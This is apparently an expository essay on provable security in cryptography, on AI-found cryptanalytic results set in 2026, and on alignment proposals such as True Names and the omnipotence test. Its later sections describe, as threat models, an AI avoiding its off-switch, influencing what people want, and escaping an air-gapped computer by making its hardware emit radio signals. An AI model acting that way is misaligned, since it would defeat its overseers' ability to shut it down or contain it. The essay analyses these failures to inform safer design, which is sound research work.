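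A large gap also doesn't mean that a scheme is weak. In Full Domain Hash, a method for signing messages, the original reduction lost a factor equal to the number of hashes the attacker computes. For the RSA-based version, Jean-Sébastien Coron lowered this factor to the number of signatures the attacker obtains. An attacker might compute 2⁶⁰ hashes alone but obtain only 2³⁰ signatures, because those have to come from the victim. With these figures, Coron's proof improved the guarantee by a factor of about a billion without any change to the scheme.

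Some reductions fail in practice because nobody can run them. In 2006, Mihir Bellare published a proof for NMAC, a method for authenticating messages, and concluded that one version was secure for up to about 2⁴⁴ queries. His reduction used a pair of messages that exists but that nobody knows how to find. Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that the underlying assumption must then also hold against attackers who are given such information. These attackers can do much better than attackers without it, so the guarantee drops to at most 2²² queries, or about four million.

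### Assumptions that someone could refute

Every proof by reduction needs an assumption, but Goldreich argues against simply assuming that the scheme is secure, because some assumptions are much easier to judge than others. His example is a zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When researchers first defined these proofs, the two requirements seemed to conflict, and it wasn't clear that any interesting examples existed. Researchers later showed that they exist for hard problems if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. That assumption is easier to judge because people have a fair amount of experience with processes that are hard to reverse and very little with zero knowledge.

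Naor proposed a more precise test. A good assumption should be falsifiable. If it is wrong, someone should be able to show this by solving a public challenge, and others should be able to check the solution efficiently. For factoring, the natural challenge is to find two large random primes given their product. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying.

Suppose a fast method can factor one such product in a million. This could be enough to refute the assumption, but the method would almost certainly fail on a single published number. Naor therefore publishes a short condition that many products satisfy, and asks for the factors of any one of them. The solver can try the method on each product until it works.

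For a generator, the challenge is a long list of pairs. Each pair contains one random string and one output of the generator, and the solver has to say which is which noticeably more often than chance. Proving an advantage of 1% this way takes on the order of 100,000 pairs. Proving an advantage of 2⁻⁸⁰ would take around 2¹⁶⁰, so nobody could even write the challenge down. Naor sorts assumptions by how hard it is to check a refutation, where ε is the success probability that the assumption rules out:

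| Assumption | What the challenger must check | Naor's class |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Two primes; the work grows with log(1/ε) | Efficiently falsifiable |
| A generator is secure | Answers for a list of pairs; the work grows with a power of 1/ε | Falsifiable |
| A block cipher or signature scheme is secure | The attacker's program, by running it | Somewhat falsifiable |
| Knowledge of exponent | No known way to check | None of these |

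The last row is the assumption that any program able to produce a certain kind of matching pair of numbers must "know" the secret exponent behind them, meaning that a companion program outputs both the pair and the exponent. To refute this, someone would have to present a program and show that it has no such companion, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

By this test, a reduction is most valuable when it replaces an assumption low in the table with one higher up. Many ciphers in use have no such reduction. Naor noted that standard block ciphers such as AES were several orders of magnitude faster than anything resting on an efficiently falsifiable assumption, but that their security was assumed directly rather than reduced to anything simpler. He also acknowledged that his classes ignore an assumption's history, which is a major reason for trusting it. An assumption that would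 be easy to refute if false may still be untested because nobody has tried.

This is why it helps to base many schemes on a few assumptions. If a hundred schemes each depend on a different hard problem, cryptanalysts have to divide their time among a hundred problems. If all the schemes depend on factoring, every failed attempt to factor large numbers is evidence that all hundred are secure.

Designers don't always follow this advice. Koblitz and Menezes describe a growing habit of inventing a new hard problem to suit each new scheme, and point out that researchers have little reason to study such problems. Solving one may not break the scheme, because the proof shows only that breaking the scheme would solve the problem, and the designers can publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption. Some of these problems turned out to be easy. One scheme was supposed to offer 128 bits of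 security, meaning that an attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, but researchers who attacked its new assumption recovered the key in a few seconds. From 2013 onward, cryptographers proposed four versions of an assumption about multilinear maps, a tool expected to make many new kinds of protocol possible, and others found that all four were false.

Sharing an assumption is also risky, because a single discovery can remove the support for every scheme that depends on it. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, adds that a party who breaks one assumption can reduce trust in others. He still considers the approach sound if people choose assumptions carefully, and he recommends combiners, which use several schemes together so that a single break doesn't defeat the whole system. For example, a sender can XOR a message with masks from two different generators that have independent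 keys. The result is secure if either generator is, but it requires a second key and roughly twice the work.

### What a correct proof can miss

Koblitz and Menezes have collected many cases in which attackers did something that the model used in the proof didn't cover. This happened twice with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that its method of encryption was secure, but his model left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a fixed length. Two years later, other researchers recovered parts of messages by sending altered ciphertexts and observing whether the receiver rejected them for bad padding or for a bad authentication tag. The designers changed the protocol to hide the difference. In 2011, Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure on the condition that the receiver never reveals why it rejected a ciphertext.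 In 2013, Paterson and another colleague showed that tiny differences in timing still revealed the reason.

Yehuda Lindell published a proof of security for Bluetooth pairing nine years before Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack on it. In the protocol, two devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with an x and a y coordinate, and the owner compares six-digit codes on their screens to make sure that nobody has interfered. The codes depend only on the x coordinates, so an attacker could replace both y coordinates with zero without changing the codes. A quarter of the time, both devices would then settle on the key 0. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object, so in his version of the protocol the codes depended on the whole point and would have exposed the attack.

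Goldreich argues that in such cases people blame the proof when they should blame the definition. His example is a definition that requires only that nobody can find the key. A "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged satisfies this definition, and the proof that it does is correct. He thinks the main advance in cryptography since the early 1980s has been in what researchers prove, because they now start by working out what security should mean. He seems right to blame the definition. But finding out whether a definition matches a real device requires examining the device, and the Bluetooth proof could not have shown whether it did.

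Proofs can also be wrong. The security proof for OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for public-key encryption, had a gap that went unnoticed for seven years. OCB2, an encryption scheme published in 2004, became an international standard in 2009, but researchers found practical attacks on it in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes list ten major flawed proofs. Seven of them come from the field's two leading conferences, where authors usually put proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read.

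A proof can even encourage a designer to remove a safeguard. When Krawczyk designed a variant of a key-agreement protocol, he dropped a check on the other party's public key because his proof didn't seem to need it. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack. Menezes found flaws in the proof, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to that attack. Koblitz discussed the protocol in a 2007 article in a magazine for mathematicians, and the article caused an uproar. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), a post on the blog *in theory*, reports that Krawczyk, Goldreich and two other cryptographers wrote letters to the editors.

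Goldreich accepts that mistakes happen but says they are far more common in work without proofs, and that the remedy is to apply rigor more carefully. Computers can help by checking each step, but only within the model that people give them. Researchers had analyzed one option in the newest version of TLS by hand and with automated tools before Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on it in 2019. The attack makes a device misidentify what it is communicating with.

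Koblitz and Menezes want to keep proofs. They grant that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. Difficulty in finding a reduction can also point to a real weakness.

The critics are less worried than Goldreich about the many proofs that treat a hash function, which condenses a message into a short string, as a random oracle that returns a fresh random value for each new input. No real function behaves this way. Goldreich and two colleagues constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any actual hash function. Koblitz and Menezes reply that all the known failures are contrived, and that some schemes built to avoid random oracles are more exposed to practical attacks. Goldreich wants to stop using the model as a measure of security and keep it only as a sanity check. He warns that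 a scheme that looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another, and that some attacks once dismissed as contrived later broke real systems. The evidence so far favors Koblitz and Menezes, who found no realistic failure in more than two decades of research. But nobody has defined "contrived" precisely enough to use it as a condition in a theorem.

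## How well are hardness assumptions holding up against AI?

A proof by reduction guarantees its conclusion only if its assumption is true, and in 2026 AI systems began to test such assumptions much harder than before. They refuted one famous conjecture about hard problems, proved another, and found better attacks on several cryptographic schemes. None of the published attacks threatens a system in use. But on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which cryptography was affected.

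### Impagliazzo's worlds

Some assumptions claim less than others and are therefore safer. In 1995, the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo sorted the main ones by describing five worlds, any of which might turn out to be ours:

| World | What is true there | Cryptography with short keys |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, so every problem with quickly checkable solutions is quick to solve | None |
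| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but hard cases are too rare to find efficiently | None |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to generate, but not together with their solutions | None |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | Ciphers with a shared key, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Secret messages between people who share no key |

Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. Researchers later added a sixth world, Obfustopia, which also has program obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that it still works but hides how it works. In the usual definition, if two programs of the same length give the same output on every input, no efficient adversary can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

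A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. It would show that every efficient algorithm for certain problems fails on some inputs, but a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. P ≠ NP could still be true if a fast algorithm solved all but one in a million instances of some problem, but a cipher that drew its keys from that problem would protect only one user in a million.

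Problems that are hard on average may also be useless for cryptography, because whoever makes a key has to know the answer. Multiplying two large random primes produces a puzzle, factoring the product, along with its solution, so multiplication is a candidate one-way function. In Pessiland, a hypothetical world where some problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist, people can easily generate hard puzzles but can't generate them together with their solutions.

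For some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, theorems do link random cases to the hardest ones. But these lattice problems are probably not among the hardest in NP, so P ≠ NP would not guarantee that they are hard. One of the theorems also has the huge gap that Koblitz and Menezes criticized.

### One conjecture refuted, another proved

3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time, growing at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. Cook (2026) reported a refutation of the hypothesis on 27 October in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

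OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis one day before Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another. An internal Claude model had found Anthropic's refutation on 16 October with no human input. In a running time of 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾, the exponent grows more slowly than n. For example, 2 to the power √n would qualify, and for 10,000 variables it would mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

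Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm tries every choice unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The refutation removes the support from every theorem that assumed the hypothesis, but it doesn't make any actual instance of 3-SAT easier.

The second result, by contrast, was a proof that a problem is hard. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2, and the permanent, which has a plus sign instead, is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. Computing the determinant of an n×n matrix takes about n³ steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent cannot be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart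 of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026 and OpenAI released another later that day.

Anthropic proved that the number of operations for an n×n matrix must grow at least as fast as n raised to a constant times the cube root of log n. Because that exponent keeps growing, the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but slowly. If the constant were 1, the bound for a 1,000×1,000 matrix would be about 500,000 operations, fewer than the matrix has entries. A similar bound for a cipher would be a historic theorem, but it would be too weak to protect anyone in practice.

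VP ≠ VNP also doesn't settle P versus NP, since ordinary programs can inspect individual digits and choose between branches, not just add and multiply. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation in October, and he raised it to 96% after the new proofs. Two days later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. OpenAI had just proved a lower bound on how much computation matrix multiplication takes, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026). She points out that even a proof of P = NP would endanger ciphers only if the resulting algorithms were fast enough to run.

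### HAWK and AES

On July 20, researchers from four universities and Anthropic released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), the five AI models tested broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 full-strength ones.

Eight days later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Earlier research had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker. The model, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert on lattices, found such a symmetry and had a working attack after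 about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a thousand processor cycles per step and the 2018 cloud prices that Rosulek used, the cost fell from about $60 million to less than a dollar. The larger versions remain impractical to attack because the number of steps still grows exponentially. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, and short keys were much of its appeal. Its designers had known about the attack since June, and the newsletter qtonicquantum reported that they withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement.

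The second attack concerned AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on 7 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack doesn't work on all 10 rounds, and even on 7 it remains impractical because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

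Some of the preliminary gains were larger. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The model's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The model also made an infeasible attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent practical. For three other designs, including the hash function SHA-1, the gains were less than tenfold.

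These results differ in how easily others can check them. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weak version of the scheme and see that it recovers the key, which is the kind of public refutation Naor wanted assumptions to allow. The AES attack takes too much computation to run, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Computer-checked proofs can help, but the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) warns that they depend heavily on the theorem's wording, which often takes a human expert to judge.

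### The lattice papers

On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of two NIST standards that are meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two devices agree on a key, and ML-DSA is used for digital signatures. To break either one, an attacker has to solve a large system of linear equations that contain small random errors. The elimination method taught in school would work on exact equations, but here each step magnifies the errors until they hide the answer.

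A fully random system needs very long keys, so the standards use structured lattices, in which a few numbers determine many others. In ML-KEM, 256 random numbers determine all 65,536 entries of a block. The smallest version arranges these blocks in a 2×2 grid and the largest in a 4×4 grid.

Cryptographers knew that attackers might exploit this structure. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted a statement by ML-KEM's designers that the best known attacks did not use it. One of Anthropic's papers gives a quantum algorithm that does. For a fixed number of blocks k along one side of the grid, its running time is quasi-polynomial in the block size n, meaning it grows roughly like n raised to the power log n. Leaving out constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

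The factors left out of this calculation are enormous at the sizes used in practice. Anthropic had shown the papers in advance to several cryptographers, who published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They estimate that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. By comparison, trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and older attacks on ML-KEM also take far less computation than the new one.

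The attack needs so much computation partly because the amount rises exponentially with a power of k. The standards keep n at 256 and get more security by increasing k, the parameter with which the attack scales worst. Aaronson, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the consequences for encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can make the computation grow more slowly with k. The review group expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make the attack anywhere near practical. It also mentions separate attacks that target structured lattices, run on ordinary computers, and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These are only slightly faster than exponential, but they show that a theorem with no direct practical use can still help codebreakers.

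Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. According to the review group, this support doesn't offset the bad news, because it applies to unstructured lattices and the standards use structured ones. Anthropic also found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme with ordinary computers.

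Before the attack paper was released, a cryptocurrency executive who knew its title posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Someone recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones until the hash matched. This did not break the hash function, because cryptographers assume that such functions are hard to reverse when the input is random, and a paper's title is far from random.

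### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. News reports, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), connected the warning to the lattice papers. That connection made the advice look odd, because the NSA was urging people to adopt the standards those papers concerned.

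Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that the NSA had been referring to weaknesses each company had separately found while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods.

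Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an attack now takes ten times less computation or a trillion times less. The companies seem to take the matter seriously, since they have moved their planned migration to post-quantum cryptography up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

### The best algorithm an adversary can find

A computationally secure scheme has to resist every efficient adversary, including one that uses an algorithm nobody has discovered yet. If an AI finds an efficient attack on a scheme, then the scheme was never secure. Anthropic and OpenAI make the same point when they write that the weaknesses "have always existed".

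Engineers choose key sizes by looking at the best known attack and adding a margin. The figure of 2⁶⁴ for HAWK-256 was the amount of work required by the best attack people had found so far, not a lower bound on the work of breaking it. Real attackers can only use algorithms they know or can discover, and AI has made discovery much easier. A key chosen today has to resist whatever algorithms models find over the next decade or more. The same problem arises for any fixed limit on an optimizer.

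An AI's failure to find an attack is some evidence that a scheme is secure, but how much depends on how hard the AI tried. In Anthropic's first runs on AES, the model reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find" and suggested a different target. The researcher told it to keep looking for something new, and within days the model found its attack. If the experiment had stopped after the first runs, the result would have looked like evidence that AES is secure.

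This is why the review group asks AI companies to publish their failures as well, including what they tried, which schemes they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. If a company reports only its successes, nobody can tell whether it broke three schemes out of four or three out of four hundred.

### Longer keys, combinations and migration

The review group recommends that users of the NIST standards choose the highest security level they can. Whether longer keys help depends on how the cost of the best attack grows with the size n:

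| Cost of the best attack | n needed for 2⁶⁴ steps | n needed for 2¹²⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to the power n | 64 | 128 |
| 2 to the power n/2 | 128 | 256 |
| n to the power log₂ n | 256 | about 2,500 |
| n cubed | about 2.6 million | about 7 trillion |

HAWK's loss resembles a move from the first row to the second, and its designers could have made up for it by doubling the key size. A quasi-polynomial attack without the huge hidden factors would require keys ten times as large for the same gain in security, and a fast polynomial attack would make the scheme unusable.

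A second response is to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, which is already common. According to Martin, about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large network company, uses ML-KEM, typically paired with an older algorithm. If two schemes each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The true figure is probably higher, because the same AI model can attack both schemes and one advance might defeat both. The review group also wants NIST to standardize more kinds of public-key scheme, even if they are less efficient.

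Governments and companies have mostly responded by speeding up the move to post-quantum cryptography. According to Otto, an executive order in June had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, although a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gives 2031 for some uses. Eight technology companies backed the acceleration in a *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later, which is a reason to migrate early, since migration can't protect messages already recorded.

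In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised people who already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change of keys is more likely to expose their data than the new attack is. The NSA's advice is for systems that still rely on older cryptography, so the two don't conflict. Both groups would benefit from software that lets them switch schemes quickly.

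Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define computational secrecy in the 1980s, argues that researchers should attack cryptography more. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from surviving scrutiny, and that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She accepts delays in publishing dangerous results, but not in looking for them. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in public trust in cryptography, because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But the HAWK case supports her, since a weakness that had escaped two years of review was found before anyone depended on the scheme. The discoveries announced in December fit her argument less well, because the open scrutiny she values can't begin until the companies publish their methods.

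None of this affects the one-time pad, whose secrecy doesn't depend on any problem being hard, but its long keys are still inconvenient.

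## Must an alignment concept survive unlimited optimization?

Some alignment researchers want concepts that hold no matter how much an adversary can compute, as the security of the one-time pad does. If a definition of human values held under any amount of optimization, nobody would need to estimate how strong future AI systems will be. Others think this demand is far too strict, or that it rests on a mistaken picture of how an AI system makes decisions.

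### A leaking radio signal

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth imagines engineers building a secure device that gives off a faint radio signal. To stop the radio signal from revealing what happens inside, they make sure it has zero correlation with the device's internal signals. An adversary later extracts information from the radio signal anyway, using fourth-order statistics.

The order of a statistic is the number of quantities multiplied together before averaging. Correlation is second-order because it uses the product of two signals. Suppose an internal signal S is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the radio signal R has the same size as S but a sign chosen by a coin flip. S × R is equally likely to be S² or −S², so its average and the correlation are both zero. Third-order averages, such as that of S² × R, are also zero.

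An adversary with its own copy of the device could compute the average of S² × R², a fourth-order statistic. If the signals were independent, this would be 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. It is 8.5, because S² × R² is 1 half the time and 16 the other half. The adversary then knows that the sizes of the two signals are related, and with a little more work can find that they are equal. From then on, every radio reading reveals the size of S, which is 1 of S's 2 bits.

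Wentworth's remedy is to require zero mutual information. The faulty design fails this requirement because its mutual information is 1 bit. If a design met the requirement, no statistic of any order would help even an unlimited adversary.

The guarantee covers only the signals that the engineers included. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the adversary might also measure the device's electricity use. Suppose the electricity use reveals a random bit, and the radio sends the XOR of that bit and a one-bit key. Neither measurement alone reveals anything about the key, but the two together reveal it completely. The engineers would therefore need zero mutual information between the key and everything the adversary can observe, taken together.

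### True Names

Wentworth offers mutual information as a counterexample to the common belief that every measure is an imperfect proxy and that nobody can therefore escape Goodhart's law. He thinks alignment needs more concepts like it, which he calls True Names.

He starts from a deliberately simple plan, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to produce the good ones. This can go wrong in two ways. People sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so a strong optimizer will produce things that only look good, like Instagram food that photographs well but tastes mediocre. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn a goal that agrees with the labels only in situations like those in training. A True Name for human values could solve the first problem. True Names for "optimizer" and "goal" could help with the second, because developers could use them to inspect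 a trained system for unintended goals.

Wentworth would also accept a pointer to human values, meaning a procedure that arrives at them without anyone writing them down. In his example, again about nails, competitive markets and reputations lead factories to make good nails, even though what makes a nail valuable is complicated. A commenter objected that this works only in a small range of circumstances and fails if the factory owner is too smart. Wentworth answered that economists have a mathematical theory of efficient markets, so people know when the pointer will fail, and he agreed that a sufficiently smart owner is one such case. This answer is reasonable, but it means the nail market is reliable only against bounded optimizers.

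To check whether a formulation is a True Name, Wentworth would prove, with both mathematics and experiments, that anything satisfying it also has the other properties people expect of the concept. In the discussion of his essay, he imagines someone in 1665 looking for a definition of force. They could measure force by how far it stretches a spring. The main reason to trust this measure is that it fits separate measurements of mass and acceleration, through the law that force equals mass times acceleration. The equivalence of the three definitions of secrecy from the 1980s is similar evidence that they capture the concept.

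Garrabrant objected that robustness to optimization follows from having a True Name but doesn't define one. In the same way, "robust to people trying to push it" describes a heavy object without explaining inertia. Wentworth mostly agreed, but added that robustness might still be a sufficient condition. Without a better definition, though, researchers can only test a candidate against the optimizers they have, and passing those tests is weak evidence that it would survive stronger ones.

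People sometimes succeed without a True Name. Wentworth acknowledges that the one-time pad seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But people got encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, because they couldn't tell which parts of a method mattered. He worries that the same mistakes with a powerful AI would look fine until it was too late to correct them.

### How close is close enough?

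The commenter who warned against measuring mutual information from a few coin tosses also objected to the radio example, because no physical device has exactly zero mutual information with its surroundings. A True Name that works only when the match is exact is useless to engineers.

Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. A slightly inaccurate proxy is harmless if it is slightly inaccurate everywhere, and the trouble comes from proxies that are accurate in familiar cases and badly wrong elsewhere. His argument is short enough to give in full. Let U(x) be the true value of an option x, let P(x) be its proxy score, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. Let p be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option that is really best. Then:

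- U(p) ≥ P(p) − e, because the proxy overrates p by at most e.
- P(p) ≥ P(b), because p has the highest proxy score.
- P(b) ≥ U(b) − e, because the proxy underrates b by at most e.

Together these give U(p) ≥ U(b) − 2e, so choosing by the proxy loses at most 2e. For example, suppose e is 1, the best option is worth 10 but scores 9, and another is worth 8.01 but scores 9.01. The optimizer picks the second and loses 1.99, just under the limit of 2.

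The bound doesn't depend on the number of options, so it holds under unlimited optimization. By Pinsker's inequality, secrecy similarly tolerates small errors, although many small leaks can add up.

The condition that the proxy be accurate everywhere is very strong. Suppose there are a billion options with true values from 0 to 100, and the proxy is within 1 of the true value for all but one of them. The exception is worth 0 and scores 200. It raises the proxy's average error by only 0.0000002, and a test of a million random options has a 0.1% chance of including it. But an optimizer that looks at every option will always choose it and lose 100, when it would have lost at most 2 without the exception. Real planning problems have far more options. If a plan has 100 steps with ten choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans.

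The proof requires that the proxy not overrate any option by more than e, because any option could be the one chosen. But it uses the limit on underrating only for the best option, so the proxy can underrate the others by any amount. Suppose developers check some plans carefully and build a grader that scores those plans to within e and scores every unchecked plan below all the checked ones. An optimizer that maximizes this grader's score will choose a plan at most 2e worse than the best checked plan, however hard it searches. However, it will never choose an unchecked plan, even a much better one.

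The commenter who had raised the objection was not satisfied, because samples alone can't give even an estimate of mutual information with a guaranteed error bound. Wentworth compared this to the halting problem. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop, but programmers routinely avoid infinite loops. Likewise, engineers can design for near-zero mutual information without being able to compute it in general. The commenter answered that programmers can read their code, while anyone studying a physical device has only a finite record of its behavior. Someone else replied that engineers know a good deal about how their hardware works, and can put enough lead around a radio to bring the leak within a chosen tolerance.

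Wentworth's comparison works when people understand the design. It gives less reassurance about a neural network, because developers can read every number in the network and still not know what it computes.

One participant, trying to strengthen Wentworth's case, distinguished two ways a secure design can fail. The designers may overlook a channel, such as the vibrations a machine makes, or they may know about a channel and overlook a way to exploit it. A True Name rules out only the second kind. The participant concluded that True Names can't secure a whole system against unlimited optimization, but they let people prove safety from stated assumptions and look for flaws in those assumptions. The Bluetooth proof had the same limitation, since it was valid for a model that left out the part of the protocol the attackers used.

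### The Omnipotence Test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a stricter standard for whole AI systems. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), he asks developers to imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If they predict that it would then do serious harm, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are confident that it will never have such power. Similarly, if NASA engineers discovered that a rare alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines, they would fix the software even if the next such alignment were a century away.

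Yudkowsky's main reason is that people can't be very confident about what an advanced system is unable to do. For example, programmers might watch for sudden gains in ability and plan to press a pause button if they see one. This works only if no gain happens faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would instead design the AI to pause itself whenever it acquired a new ability, until someone approved its use. He also prefers an AI that chooses only from approved kinds of plan over one that avoids a list of forbidden kinds. If an AI limited to approved kinds suddenly had many new options, it would use none of them until people had approved more kinds of plan.

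A system can pass the test by stopping, so it doesn't have to use unlimited power well. In this respect the test requires less than a True Name of human values would, but whatever triggers the stop has to be reliable.

In another respect, the test demands more than cryptographers ever do. An unlimited adversary attacking a one-time pad can perform any computation but sees only the ciphertext. An omniscient adversary would already know the key, so no cipher could pass an omnipotence test. Cryptographers have to accept this because, unlike AI developers, they don't build the thing they are guarding against. Yudkowsky asks why developers would build an optimizer that would hurt them if it could.

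Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes a design rule that developers should never run a computation that searches for ways to harm them. Developers who disconnect an AI's computer from the internet, expecting the AI to look for a way out and fail, are betting that they have thought of everything it might try. The AI might, for instance, time its memory accesses so that the hardware emits cellphone signals. Under the rule, the search is a bug even if it finds nothing.

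Disconnecting the computer is still a good idea as a backup, just as nuclear power plants have concrete containment shells even though they are designed not to melt down. Yudkowsky wants the main design to be safe at any level of ability, but he allows backups to assume a bounded adversary, based on estimates of the system's real abilities. The backups are supposed to prevent a catastrophe if the main design fails and the system has only realistic powers.

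Nobody yet knows how to follow the rule. A robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so a general search for ways to fetch coffee will, by default, include ways to avoid being switched off. Several obvious fixes fail:

- If developers reward the robot for having an off-switch, it wants the switch to exist but not to be pressed.
- If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to influence what people want.
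- If they make it want to shut down once someone presses the switch, it may first build another machine to fetch the coffee.

In a comment on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, someone addressed as Paul asked whether a system must remain safe if only one of its parts became omniscient. This might matter if, for example, one part proposes plans and another checks them. Paul thought the requirement was ambitious and probably unnecessary, because he didn't expect large differences in ability to arise unnoticed. He wasn't persuaded by the objection that, if a larger difference would be disastrous, the real one might not be small enough, because he thought people could say fairly precisely how small it needed to be.

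The respondent said the designers should make the system detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then restrain that part or shut down. The respondent also asked what would keep Paul's system safe if the difference did become large. Another commenter thought this missed the point, because Paul had said that a large difference was unlikely, not that it would be safe.

Both positions require someone to decide how large a difference between the system's parts is too large. The reply needs that number as a threshold for its detector, and Paul thinks people can supply it. Paul relies on the system never crossing the threshold, while the reply's proposal is a system that fails safely if it does. The second approach seems better where it is feasible, because it tolerates a mistake about how quickly a part can improve, but it still depends on a detector that works when one part is much smarter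 than the rest.

### Does anything look for the flaws?

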